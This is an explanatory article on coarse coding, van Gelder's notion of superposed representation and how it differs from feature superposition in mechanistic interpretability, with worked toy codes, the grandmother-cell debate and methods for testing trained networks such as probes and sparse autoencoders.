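Hinton and colleagues asked how wide the fields should be. In their main example, units that are either on or off represent the position of a dot on a plane. They measured accuracy by the number of different activity patterns that arise as the dot moves a standard distance. In a local code, each unit has its own small zone, and the zones cover the plane without overlapping. A thousand such units on a square make a grid of about 32 by 32, so a dot crossing the square passes through only about 32 zones. Accuracy therefore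 grows with the square root of the number of units, or with the *k*th root if the stimulus varies in *k* dimensions, such as position, orientation and size.

In the coarse code, the zones are overlapping circles of radius *r* with randomly scattered centres. Whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle, one unit switches on or off and the pattern changes. The dot enters and leaves every circle whose centre lies within *r* of its path, so each of these circles contributes two changes. Their centres lie in a strip of width 2*r* along the path, so the number of changes is proportional to *nr*, where *n* is the number of units. Accuracy is therefore proportional to *nr* too. With a thousand circles on a square of side 1 and a radius of 0.05, the strip contains about 100 centres, and the pattern changes about 200 times as the dot moves along its path. Doubling the radius gives about 400 changes.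 Larger fields make the code more accurate, although each unit becomes less specific.

The gain comes with more sharing of units between neighbouring positions. About 8 units are active for each position at a radius of 0.05, and about 31 at 0.1. Hinton and colleagues attributed the gain to the units carrying more information. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit on average, and a unit that is rarely on conveys far less. In the local code, each of the thousand units is on for one position in a thousand and conveys about 0.011 bits, compared with about 0.2 bits in the coarse code with a radius of 0.1.

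In *k* dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder whose cross-section grows with *r* to the power *k* − 1, so accuracy is proportional to

*n r*ᵏ⁻¹

Doubling the radius doubles accuracy in a plane, and multiplies it by 32 for a feature with six dimensions, such as the end of an edge with a position and orientation in three-dimensional space. Hinton and colleagues suggested that this may be why units in the visual cortex often have large receptive fields. The usual explanation is that large fields help the brain to recognise a thing wherever it appears, but on their account the fields help to locate it precisely.

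Hinton gives a simpler version in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*. Three grids of large cells lie over one another, each shifted a little, and each large cell covers nine small ones. One active cell in each grid is enough to identify the small cell that contains the point. Each grid needs a ninth as many units as the small cells would, so the three together need a third as many. Hinton adds that coarse coding does not help in one dimension. This matches the formula, since *r* to the power 0 is 1. On a line every field has two ends, however long it is, so a longer field gives a moving dot no more edges to cross.

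### Positions along a line

The sharing is easiest to see with positions on a line. If unit *i* responds to positions *i* to *i* + 3, each unit covers four positions and each position activates four units.

| Position | Active units | Units shared with position 4 | Overlap with position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | – | – |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3/5 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 2/6 |
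| 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 1/7 |
| 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | none | 0 |

By the overlap measure used for "cat" and "dog", superposition is partial and decreases with distance, and positions four or more steps apart share no units. A single answer to whether this code is superposed would hide that pattern, and so would an average over all pairs of positions. The average would shrink towards zero as the line grew longer, even though every position still shared units with its neighbours.

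Unit 1 stops responding after position 4 and unit 4 starts responding there, so activity in those two alone identifies the position. Units 2 and 3 could fail without any loss for a dot at position 4, although they are essential for dots elsewhere. Whether they "help to represent" position 4 again depends on whether the analyst counts the units that are normally active or only those the system needs.

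Sharing units creates ambiguity when several dots appear together. Dots at 4 and 7 activate units 1 to 7, but so do dots at 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the two cases produce the same pattern. Hinton and colleagues described this as a trade-off between accuracy, which is how finely the code places a single dot, and resolution, which is how close two dots can be and still be distinguished. Their rule of thumb was that a field should be about as wide as the usual distance between things present at the same time. In this example, that means dots about four steps apart, which share no units. So when units are only on or off, the contents that a coarse code can safely represent together are mostly those that are not superposed.

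Units do better if each one's activity is the number of dots in its field. Dots at 4 and 7 then give unit 4 a value of 2 and the other six units a value of 1, whereas four dots in a row produce different values. Because unit 4's value depends on both dots at once, this is a small case of occasion-level superposition in activations. Hinton and colleagues thought that such counting would let a code tolerate a few nearby points but not many.

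They also noted a limit on how other units can use a coarse code. Positions 4 and 5 have similar patterns, as the chimpanzee and the gorilla do, so they tend to have similar effects. This helps when neighbouring positions need similar responses, which is nearly always true of space at a fine enough scale, but it is a handicap when two neighbours need opposite responses.

Hinton and colleagues extended coarse coding from continuous spaces to any collection of items by giving each unit a set of items instead of a region. The active units together pick out the items that belong to all their sets. Which contents are superposed, and to what degree, depends on the sets that the designer chose or that training produced.

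### Reading one unit on its own

Many psychologists and neuroscientists draw the line between local and distributed codes differently from van Gelder. Thorpe wrote in 1995 that an observer can interpret a single unit's activity directly if the code is local, but must know the state of other units if it is distributed. The computer scientist Tony Plate restated this in 2002 as an equivalent way of defining distributed representation. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, quotes both and makes this the only test, counting a unit as localist if its activity has a meaning on its own.

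The two tests give the same result for the dense code with random numbering, where one active neuron only narrows sixteen objects to an arbitrary eight and so has hardly any meaning. They give different results for the semi-local code and for coarse coding. The semi-local code's "red" neuron is easy to interpret, so the code is local by Roy's test, but objects of the same colour share that neuron. In coarse coding, a unit that responds to positions 1 to 4 has an interpretable, though imprecise, meaning, but neighbouring positions share the unit.

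Roy also points to McClelland and Rumelhart's well-known 1981 interactive activation model of reading. It has units for the strokes that make up letters, units for letters in each position, and units for whole words. Each word activates several letter units, and each letter unit serves many words. So the letter layer meets the 1986 definition of a distributed representation, although nearly everyone calls the model localist. Roy concludes that sharing is a property of the model's structure, and that the model is called "localist" solely because each unit has a meaning.

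Spratling and Johnson had already identified a weakness in this conclusion. If a code is distributed only because its units' preferred stimuli have no names, then inventing names for those stimuli would make it local without changing the network. Van Gelder's test depends on the list of contents, but not on whether the stimuli have names.

How a neuron is classified can depend on the test. Roy cites a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to pictures of the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and counts it among the cells whose activity can be interpreted alone. By van Gelder's criterion, a neuron that helps to represent both towers is a shared resource, unless what it represents is something like "famous tower".

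### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

A dispute in *Psychological Review* centred on that last question, what exactly a neuron represents. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that neuroscientists had too quickly rejected the "grandmother cell", a neuron that codes for one familiar person, object or word. He relied on recordings of neurons that respond very selectively. He also distinguished what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In the interactive activation model, the input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and weakly activates the unit for "blue", but the "blue" unit still codes only for "blue".

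Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that a representation is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of entities. In the same reading model, the letter layer is local relative to letters and distributed relative to words. Bowers had denied that this layer represents words at all, because a pattern over letter units cannot do what a word unit does. Plaut and McClelland thought he must mean where the model's knowledge lies, not its activity. Only the connections of the "time" unit store the fact that those four letters make a word, so without that unit the model no longer treats "time" as a word. In the terms used here, the two sides had chosen different resources, since Bowers's claim fits the weights and the usual definitions concern activations.

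Plaut and McClelland also doubted that recordings could show what Bowers wanted. One study had found a single neuron, among 850, that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. It might also have responded to faces that the experimenters never showed, or to some detail that only one of the 27 had. To prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, an experimenter would have to test it on everything. Plaut and McClelland preferred to estimate how many things a neuron responds to. Researchers had calculated that a familiar object activates about two in a thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. With a billion neurons in the region, that is two million neurons per object, and each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 objects. If those numbers are right, neurons respond to many objects even in a code where very few of them are active at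 a time.

Bowers divided distributed codes into three types. In dense and coarse codes, many units are active for each thing, but a unit in a dense code responds to unrelated things and a unit in a coarse code responds to similar ones. In sparse codes, few units are active, and each responds to unrelated things. Plaut and McClelland replaced these types with two scales: the fraction of neurons that are active, and how unrelated the things are that activate a given neuron. Van Gelder's criterion depends on how far the resources representing two contents coincide, which neither scale measures. The second scale comes closer because it describes which contents share a neuron. In a coarse code these are similar contents, and in a randomly numbered dense code they can be almost any.

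Their deepest objection was that localists had never said what counts as one thing. McClelland's grandmother is a clear case, but one of the tulips on his dining table is not, nor is the toast that Bowers ate on a particular morning. A person meets most objects only once, so recognition must draw on experience with other objects. A localist can assign one unit to a whole class, as the reading model does with its unit for every printed instance of "time". But there are many kinds of toast, and however finely the localist divides the class, a single unit will still cover slices that differ in ways that matter in some context. If every past slice has its own unit instead, recognising a new slice draws on many units, and the knowledge is no longer in one place.

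In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers repeats his 2010 answer that the grandmother cell theory concerns familiar categories and that nobody ever proposed a neuron for every possible experience. On this account, McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise one unit for all tulips is enough, and the vividness of each tulip may come from the particular set of neurons active throughout the visual system.

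This answers the complaint that a brain has too few neurons for every tulip, but Bowers also concedes more than he suggests. On his account, individual tulips that McClelland cannot name or recognise again differ by patterns over neurons that presumably serve many other flowers too. So both sides can accept a shared code for individual tulips, while still disagreeing about whether familiar categories have units of their own. Page, another defender of localist models, wrote that his position requires local representations of certain entities, such as words, but does not require anyone to reject distributed representation. Under van Gelder's criterion, Plaut and McClelland's point holds whoever is right about the brain. A tulip unit is local if the contents are kinds of flower, but the same unit is a resource shared by every tulip if the contents are individual tulips.

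The table answers three questions about each code for the contents specified in the second column. The last row covers the small eight-weight memory with overlapping inputs, for comparison.

| Code | Contents | Extended? | Shared? | Many contents at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 16 neurons | Coloured shapes | No | No | Yes, on separate neurons |
| Semi-local, 8 neurons | Coloured shapes | Yes, 2 neurons each | Partly, if colour or shape is the same | Only some sets |
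| Semi-distributed, 6 neurons | Coloured shapes | Yes, 6 each | Fully | No |
| Dense, 4 neurons | Coloured shapes | Yes, 4 each | Fully | No |
| Dedicated copies | Concepts | Yes | No | Yes, on separate neurons |
| Mental image | Things within one image | Yes | No | Yes, in separate places |
| Coarse, on/off units | Positions | Yes | Partly, less with distance | Yes, if far enough apart |
| Coarse, counting units | Positions | Yes | Partly, less with distance | Yes, including a few neighbours |
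| Eight-weight memory | Associations | Yes, 8 weights each | Fully | Yes, in the same weights |

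## The different meaning of superposition in interpretability research

Olah sorted Thorpe's codes by superposition, meaning whether a code represents more things than it has neurons. This is now the usual meaning of the word in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks through their internal parts. Van Gelder instead used it to mean that the same resources represent several contents. Other researchers use it for adding vectors, or for holding several items in mind at once. A network can have one of these properties and lack another, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

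### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the standard definition of feature superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of *m* neurons has *m* dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or showing a dog's snout, but the term has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, or only properties that people can understand, but they preferred to count the properties that would each reliably get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They admitted that this was slightly circular. As with van Gelder's criterion, then, one can apply the definition only after deciding which contents to count.

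The framework also assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of the layer's states. If *n* features have directions *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and strengths *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the state of the layer is

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

where an absent feature has a strength of 0. Researchers call the claim that trained networks work like this the linear representation hypothesis.

A later unit can read a feature by taking the inner product of the state and the feature's direction, that is, by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. If the directions all have length 1 and are orthogonal, this gives each feature's strength exactly. But *m* dimensions allow at most *m* orthogonal directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of another, which is called interference.

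The overlap can be small. Among *n* directions of length 1, at least one pair must have an inner product whose size is at least

√( (*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)) )

For three features in two dimensions, this limit is 0.5. For 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it is only 0.022. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that only very regular arrangements reach the limit. Interference also does less harm if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. A nonlinear function can then remove much of the remaining interference. The usual one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

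Researchers have turned this idea into several formal tests. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes the directions the columns of a matrix *W*, so that *W*ᵀ*W* contains the inner product of every pair. The code has superposition if *W*ᵀ*W* is not invertible, which happens when some direction is a weighted sum of the others. This must happen whenever *n* is greater than *m*.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) instead set two requirements for superposition. Each feature in the set must have a non-zero inner product with at least one other, and a single decoder, which may be nonlinear, must be able to recover every feature from the layer's state to within a stated tolerance. If a linear decoder is accurate enough for a feature, they call the superposition linear. They added linear superposition as a category because overlap can help when features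 tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do in text.

The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures the degree of superposition. For each feature, it finds the other feature with the most similar direction, takes the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, and averages the results. A score of 0 means all the directions are orthogonal.

These tests can disagree. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents only two of the many features in its input, along directions 60 degrees apart. Their inner product is 0.5, and *W*ᵀ*W* is invertible, so the code has no superposition by the 2022 test. It does have superposition by the 2026 definition, because the directions overlap and a linear decoder can recover both features. Its *SynthSAEBench* score is 0.5, the same as for three features spaced evenly around a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and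 colleagues, 2026) adopts the two requirements of Prieto and colleagues but separately measures the packing degree, the number of recoverable features per dimension. Only a packing degree above 1 shows that features outnumber dimensions.

### Four small codes

Codes with one or two neurons are enough to show that feature superposition differs from van Gelder's property. In each of these codes, a feature is either present with strength 1 or absent.

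In the 45-degree code, two neurons represent two features along the orthogonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons help to represent both features, so the features are extended and fully superposed by van Gelder's criterion. If only the first feature is present and we set the first neuron to 0, the reading for that feature falls from 1 to 0.5, and the reading for the absent feature changes from 0 to −0.5. When both features are present, the state is (1.41, 0), and its inner product with either direction is 1. The same neurons therefore represent both features in one state, as van Gelder's thesis requires, and a linear readout recovers both exactly. But there is no feature superposition, because the code has only two features in two dimensions.

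The same construction works with any number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues noted that every neuron can take part in representing every input while the feature directions stay orthogonal. They also noted that a linear readout works equally well on such a code and on one with a neuron for each feature. They concluded that "a code can be fully 'distributed' and also have no superposition".

The 120-degree code has three features in a plane. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use it to represent colours, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has an inner product of −0.5, the smallest overlap possible for three directions in two dimensions. The code has feature superposition because it has more features than dimensions. By van Gelder's criterion, only green and blue are fully superposed, because they use the same two neurons. Red leaves the second neuron at 0,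 so it is not extended and shares only the first neuron with green and blue.

If only green is present, the readings are 1 for green and −0.5 for red and blue, which ReLU turns into 0. If green and blue are both present, the state is (−1, 0). The readings are then 0.5 for green and blue and, after ReLU, 0 for red, so the right colours appear at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the state is the same as for no colour at all. With strengths between 0 and 1, a dark red of strength ⅓ also has the same state as a salmon pink made from red at full strength and green and blue at ⅔. If no input contains more than two of the colours, different inputs always have different states. Representing more features than there are dimensions thus limits how many of them one state can represent at once.

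In the opposed pair, one neuron represents two features, with an activation of +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Because the two features share one dimension, they are in feature superposition. They also use exactly the same resource, so they are fully superposed by Clark's test, although neither is extended. But the neuron cannot represent both at once, because their contributions add up to 0, which is also its activation when both are absent. The opposed pair therefore fails van Gelder's requirement that one state represent many contents, which the 45-degree code meets without feature superposition.

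Shi and colleagues calculated how well a decoder can read the opposed pair, using a score that is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. If each feature is present independently with probability *p*, a ReLU decoder scores 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 0.95 when *p* is 0.05. It makes mistakes only when both features are present. The best linear decoder scores 0.5, however rare the features are. A researcher who tried only linear decoders might therefore conclude that the neuron represented neither feature well.

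Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe a larger case of the same kind. They use "distributed" for a feature that is spread over several neurons, which is called extended here. They imagine a hundred neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. A text is rarely both, so the network can use the context to determine which feature a neuron represents. They conclude that "we can have polysemantic neurons and superposition without a distributed representation". They add that one could count the context as part of each feature's representation, which would make the features extended. The context also matters for Prieto and colleagues' definition, because no decoder could recover the features from the hundred neurons alone.

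The last code gives each of two features its own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and has neither property. Both features can still be present at once, giving the state (1, 1), but they are on separate neurons.

| Code | Features / dimensions | Extended? | Shared neurons? | Several contents at once on shared neurons? | Feature superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-degree | 2 / 2 | Yes | Fully | Yes | No |
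| 120-degree | 3 / 2 | Green and blue only | Fully for green and blue, partly for red | Two, but not all three | Yes |
| Opposed pair | 2 / 1 | No | Fully | No | Yes |
| One neuron per feature | 2 / 2 | No | No | No | No |

### Turning the axes

The result for the 45-degree code depends on treating the neurons as its parts. If we instead describe each state by its position on axes drawn along the two feature directions, the features become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has its own part. Van Gelder's criterion now classifies the code as local, although the network is the same, its states carry the same information, and the code still has two features and two dimensions.

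Turning the axes does not make every code local. The inner product of two directions is a sum with one term for each axis. If the sum is not 0, at least one term is not 0, and both features use that axis. Features whose directions are not perpendicular therefore share at least one axis in any set of perpendicular axes. Turning the axes can still change how many they share. If we turn the axes of the 120-degree code by 15 degrees, all three colours use both axes, and the code becomes fully superposed.

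We therefore need a reason to treat one set of axes as the real parts. Elhage and colleagues look for one in the network's architecture. Many layers apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the direct outputs of such a function.

Other layers have no privileged basis. Examples are word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input, and the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. If we multiplied the word embeddings by any invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse, the coordinates would change but the network's outputs would not. It therefore means little to say that two features share a coordinate. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural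 Representation Spaces* (2026) therefore treats feature superposition as a property of the space, not of individual neurons.

Van Gelder's idea can still apply to these spaces if we count features as superposed only when some of them share a part on every set of axes, including axes that are not perpendicular. If the feature directions are linearly independent, we can place one axis along each, and no two features share a part. If they are not independent, some features must share a part whatever axes we choose, because non-zero vectors that use separate axes are always independent. Features therefore pass this test exactly when *W*ᵀ*W* is not invertible, which is the 2022 definition of feature superposition. Van Gelder's idea matches that definition only if we drop his requirement that one state carry many contents, because the opposed pair also passes the test.

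*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes feature superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. This is correct if "distributed" means that contents share resources, because features cannot each have a separate part when there are fewer parts than features. But it is incorrect if "distributed" means extended, as Gurnee and colleagues use the word.

### Polysemantic neurons

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature. Those features need not be unrelated, but with thousands of features many of them will be. Feature superposition is therefore a good reason to expect polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Researchers often reason the other way and suspect superposition because they have found polysemantic neurons. The 45-degree code shows why that inference fails, since both of its neurons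 respond to two features although neither needs to.

The blog post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemantic neurons as an observation and feature superposition as one possible explanation. Among the other explanations is that training may stop at a solution that works well but happens to mix features. Mixing can also be part of the computation. Suppose a small network has to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. It can use the identity

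*xy* = ( (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² ) / 4

and approximate the two squares with ReLU neurons. Each neuron then responds to both *x* and *y*, although there are only two features. An analyst who varied one input at a time would find the neurons puzzling, while one who looked for *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* would not. The post's author thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real networks, but has no concrete example of a trained network in which something else does.

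According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. It adds that dictionary learning, a family of methods for finding feature directions in a layer's activity, can produce interpretable features even without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues explain that an analyst can show that a neuron is polysemantic by studying that neuron, but must identify more features than there are neurons to show feature superposition.

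A polysemantic neuron is a shared resource in van Gelder's sense if it helps to represent the features it responds to. His criterion also covers neurons that are not polysemantic. For example, Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron "faceted" if it responds to related things, such as knives, forks and spoons. If each kind of cutlery counts as a separate content, all three share the neuron, just as unrelated contents would.

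### Composition and superposition

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "distributed representation", which Olah thinks covers two strategies. In composition, a network represents a thing by combining independent features, as in Thorpe's semi-local code, which has separate neurons for colours and shapes. In superposition, a network represents more things than it has neurons. Olah also mentions codes like the 45-degree one, whose features merely don't line up with the neurons. He calls this sense of "distributed" trivial and ignores it, because rotating a code does not change its geometry. Van Gelder's criterion, applied to neurons, classifies these same codes as fully superposed.

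Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same limited set of states. A layer of *m* on-off neurons has 2ᵐ states. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ states, so *n* cannot be greater than *m*. Four neurons can therefore represent four features that combine freely or sixteen that never occur together.

Codes between these extremes are possible if the features combine only in small groups. Suppose there are ten features and at most two occur at a time. The network then needs one state for no features, ten for single features and 45 for pairs, 56 in total. Six neurons have 64 states, so in principle they are enough. But a later layer also has to tell these states apart, and Olah notes that this takes a nonlinear step when the code is densely packed.

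Van Gelder's criterion does not distinguish composition from superposition in Olah's sense. As the semi-local code showed, composition alone produces partial superposition in van Gelder's sense when the contents are whole objects. LibreTexts likewise classifies concepts as superposed when a model builds them from shared features. In Olah's terms, a code with one neuron for each of those features has composition and no superposition. The distinction matters for claims about the benefits of distributed representation, because Olah links generalisation to new cases with composition and using fewer neurons with superposition, and thinks that more of one usually means less of the other.

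### Adding vectors and holding several items

The sum in the formula for *h* also has a history of its own. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, was looking for a way to represent strings and sentences in a network, partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He defined a "superpositional representation of conjunction", in which the vector for several propositions together is the sum of their separate vectors. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, restate the definition as

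Ψ(*p*₁ ∧ *p*₂ ∧ …) = Ψ(*p*₁) + Ψ(*p*₂) + …

where Ψ(*p*) is the vector that represents *p*, and ∧ means "and".

Addition ignores order, so "ab" and "ba" would have the same vector if a string's vector were just the sum of its letters' vectors. Smolensky therefore binds each letter to its position before adding, by multiplying every entry of the letter's vector by every entry of the position's vector. If a is (1, 0), b is (0, 1), the first position is (1, 1) and the second position is (1, −1), then "ab" is (1, 1, 1, −1) and "ba" is (1, −1, 1, 1).

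Binding does not remove every ambiguity. The strings "ax" and "by" together have the same sum as "ay" and "bx", whatever vectors we choose for letters and positions, because both pairs contain the same four bindings. The same ambiguity arises with the red triangle and the blue square.

Additive superposition requires neither shared neurons nor more features than neurons. A local code with one neuron per feature is additive, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1), the state for both features together. Smolensky often required the patterns to be linearly independent so that different sums would not coincide, and noted that *n* such patterns need at least *n* units. A code that meets this condition has no feature superposition by the 2022 test. Thorpe's densest code shares all its neurons but is not additive, because the sum of two objects' patterns does not represent the two objects together.

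Klindt and colleagues cite van Gelder and Elhage for the idea that networks combine several features linearly in a shared space, and they take additivity to follow from it. Van Gelder's criterion concerns shared resources and doesn't specify how contents combine. Klindt and colleagues tested additivity with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, which is a reasonable test of that property. But a local code would also pass it, so it provides no evidence of superposition in van Gelder's sense.

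Some interpretability research still uses the additive sense. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines concepts as being in superposition if the network's state is the sum of a part for each concept and a remainder. Each part may vary in several dimensions, which suits concepts such as time and place. The definition does not require that there be more concepts than dimensions or that the concepts' parts overlap, so a network with one neuron per concept would satisfy it.

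Psychologists who discuss the superposition catastrophe mean a layer that must keep several items active at once, as working memory does. This differs from feature superposition, but the two can occur together. Shi and colleagues describe a recurrent network that must repeat each input after a delay, so it has to track which features arrived and how long ago. They call the result temporal superposition. With three features and a delay of four steps, there are 3 × 5 = 15 combinations of feature and age, so a state with fewer than 15 dimensions must overlap some of them or drop them.

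### Telling which sense a paper uses

A paper's wording is often enough to tell which sense it uses. If the paper gives a formal definition, checking which of the small codes satisfy it is more reliable. The table shows the answers for each sense.

| Sense | Usual wording | One neuron per feature | 45-degree code | Opposed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gelder's | Resources, traces, the same weights | No | Yes | Shared neuron, but never both contents at once |
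| Feature superposition | Features, dimensions, sparsity, interference | No | No | Yes |
| Additive | Sum, conjunction, joint meaning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several items held at once | Working memory, ambiguity, catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No |

The symbols for features and dimensions differ between papers, which can confuse readers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* writes the superposition hypothesis as *m* ≫ *d*, where *m* is the number of features and *d* is the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues swap the two letters, so in their notation the same formula would mean that there are far more dimensions than features.

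In feature superposition, the shared resource is a layer's activations, whereas van Gelder's criterion also applies to weights that store many associations. The closest modern counterpart to such weights is what *Toy Models of Superposition* calls "model level" superposition, in which a single set of parameters stores several independent models. Shi and colleagues exclude from their survey a similar use of the word, for merging separately trained models into one set of weights, along with unrelated uses in quantum physics and communications engineering.

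A paper's citations don't reliably show which sense of superposition it uses. Modell cites Smolensky and Elhage together for a definition that matches only Smolensky's sense. A paper that cites van Gelder may be making a claim about sums or about the number of features, in which case its evidence has to be judged against that claim.

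## How to test a trained network for superposed contents

In a trained network, the analyst has to discover by experiment which parts represent which contents, whereas a designer decided this for Thorpe's codes and the eight-weight memory. The steps for applying van Gelder's criterion stay the same, from choosing the parts to comparing the columns of the dependence table. The analyst then repeats the measurement on rotated axes, to see whether the result reflects the choice of axes, and on an untrained network, to see whether it would have appeared without learning.

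### Choosing the parts

Neurons are the natural parts to examine in a layer with a privileged basis. A transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, so it is better to test whether the contents' directions are linearly independent. Weights are the right parts to examine if the question is what a network has stored rather than what it is currently representing.

A test of one layer can miss parts of a representation in other layers. Gurnee and colleagues examined language models one layer at a time, although they thought that such models almost certainly spread features over several layers. A finding that two contents share no neurons therefore applies only to the layer tested. Examining more layers cannot overturn a finding that they do share neurons, although it can change the degree of overlap.

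### Listing the contents

The list of contents should rest on evidence other than the responses of the parts under test. If an analyst names contents after whatever each neuron responds to most strongly, every neuron will get its own content, and any code will look local. The strongest responses are also a poor guide to content. Shi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the inputs that most activate a random direction form a coherent-looking group about as often as the inputs that most activate a real neuron.

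The task a network performs helps identify which contents it represents. A network that solves logic problems must respond differently to different kinds of problem, and a network that predicts legal chess moves needs information about the board. When the task doesn't show whether a network represents a particular content, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations.

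A successful probe shows that information about a property is present in a network, but not that the network represents the property. In Thorpe's local code, a probe can detect red by summing the activity of the neurons for the four red objects, although the code has no unit for red. An analyst who added "red" and "triangle" to the list of represented contents on this evidence would report superposition in a code that gives each object its own neuron.

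Gurnee and colleagues ran into the same problem in real language models in 2023. They probed for over 100 features in seven models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and limited each probe to a small number of neurons. If a probe for athletes does badly with one neuron and well with several, shared neurons may represent athletes jointly, or the layer may have a separate neuron for each kind of athlete and the probe may add them up. Looking at individual athletes helps to decide, because one athlete should activate all of the neurons in the first case and only one in the second.

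Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons of this kind. On closer inspection, most of them responded to anything connected with a sport, and the apparent hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada. They also noted a case that this check cannot settle. A probe for living female footballers might need three neurons, for "living", "female" and "footballer", and all three would be active together even though none is in superposition.

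Their best evidence for shared neurons came from 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. In the early layers, they found many neurons that responded to one of these compounds but not to other phrases containing either word. The same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security" reliably, but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed.

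By van Gelder's criterion, "social security" is extended over three neurons and partially superposed with the other phrases that use them. Gurnee and colleagues argued that such phrases are easy to pack into shared neurons because only one two-word phrase can end at any given point in a text. The layer therefore never needs to represent two of them in the same state, so the superposition is only scheme-level. The evidence also shows only which neurons respond, and it remains open whether the rest of the network uses the sum of their activations.

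A probe can detect information that a network has never learned to use. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 chess study in which a probe on a transformer with random weights predicted castling rights with a score of 0.89. Castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation of the game, both of which are visible in the input. The next steps therefore rely on interventions.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of contents

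Since about 2023, many researchers have used sparse autoencoders to draw up the list automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that the analyst trains to reproduce the states of one layer. For a state *h*, it calculates the activity of many units, known as latents, and then rebuilds the state from them:

*z*ᵢ = ReLU(*u*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

*ĥ* = *c* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts *u*, *b*, *c* and *d* to reduce ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ, with each *d*ᵢ held at length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises latent activity so that only a few latents are active for any one input. Each *d*ᵢ is a candidate feature direction, which researchers interpret by looking at the inputs that activate its latent.

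In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training three autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's states. Artificially raising a latent's activity changed the model's output in ways that fitted the latent's interpretation, which is evidence that the model uses that latent's direction.

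If these latents correspond to contents of the model, a single state carries many contents at once, as van Gelder requires. It is harder to tell whether the contents share parts. The layer is in the residual stream, so the analyst has to show that the contents' directions are linearly dependent, for example by showing that they outnumber the dimensions. The number of latents does not show this, because an autoencoder with more latents than the layer has dimensions will produce more directions than dimensions, whatever the model represents.

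The number of latents in use is no better as a count. Some latents were "dead", meaning inactive over ten million tokens. Their share rose from 2 per cent in the smallest autoencoder to 35 and then 65 per cent in the two larger ones, leaving about 1 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live latents. The number of live latents keeps growing with the size of the autoencoder, which the researchers chose.

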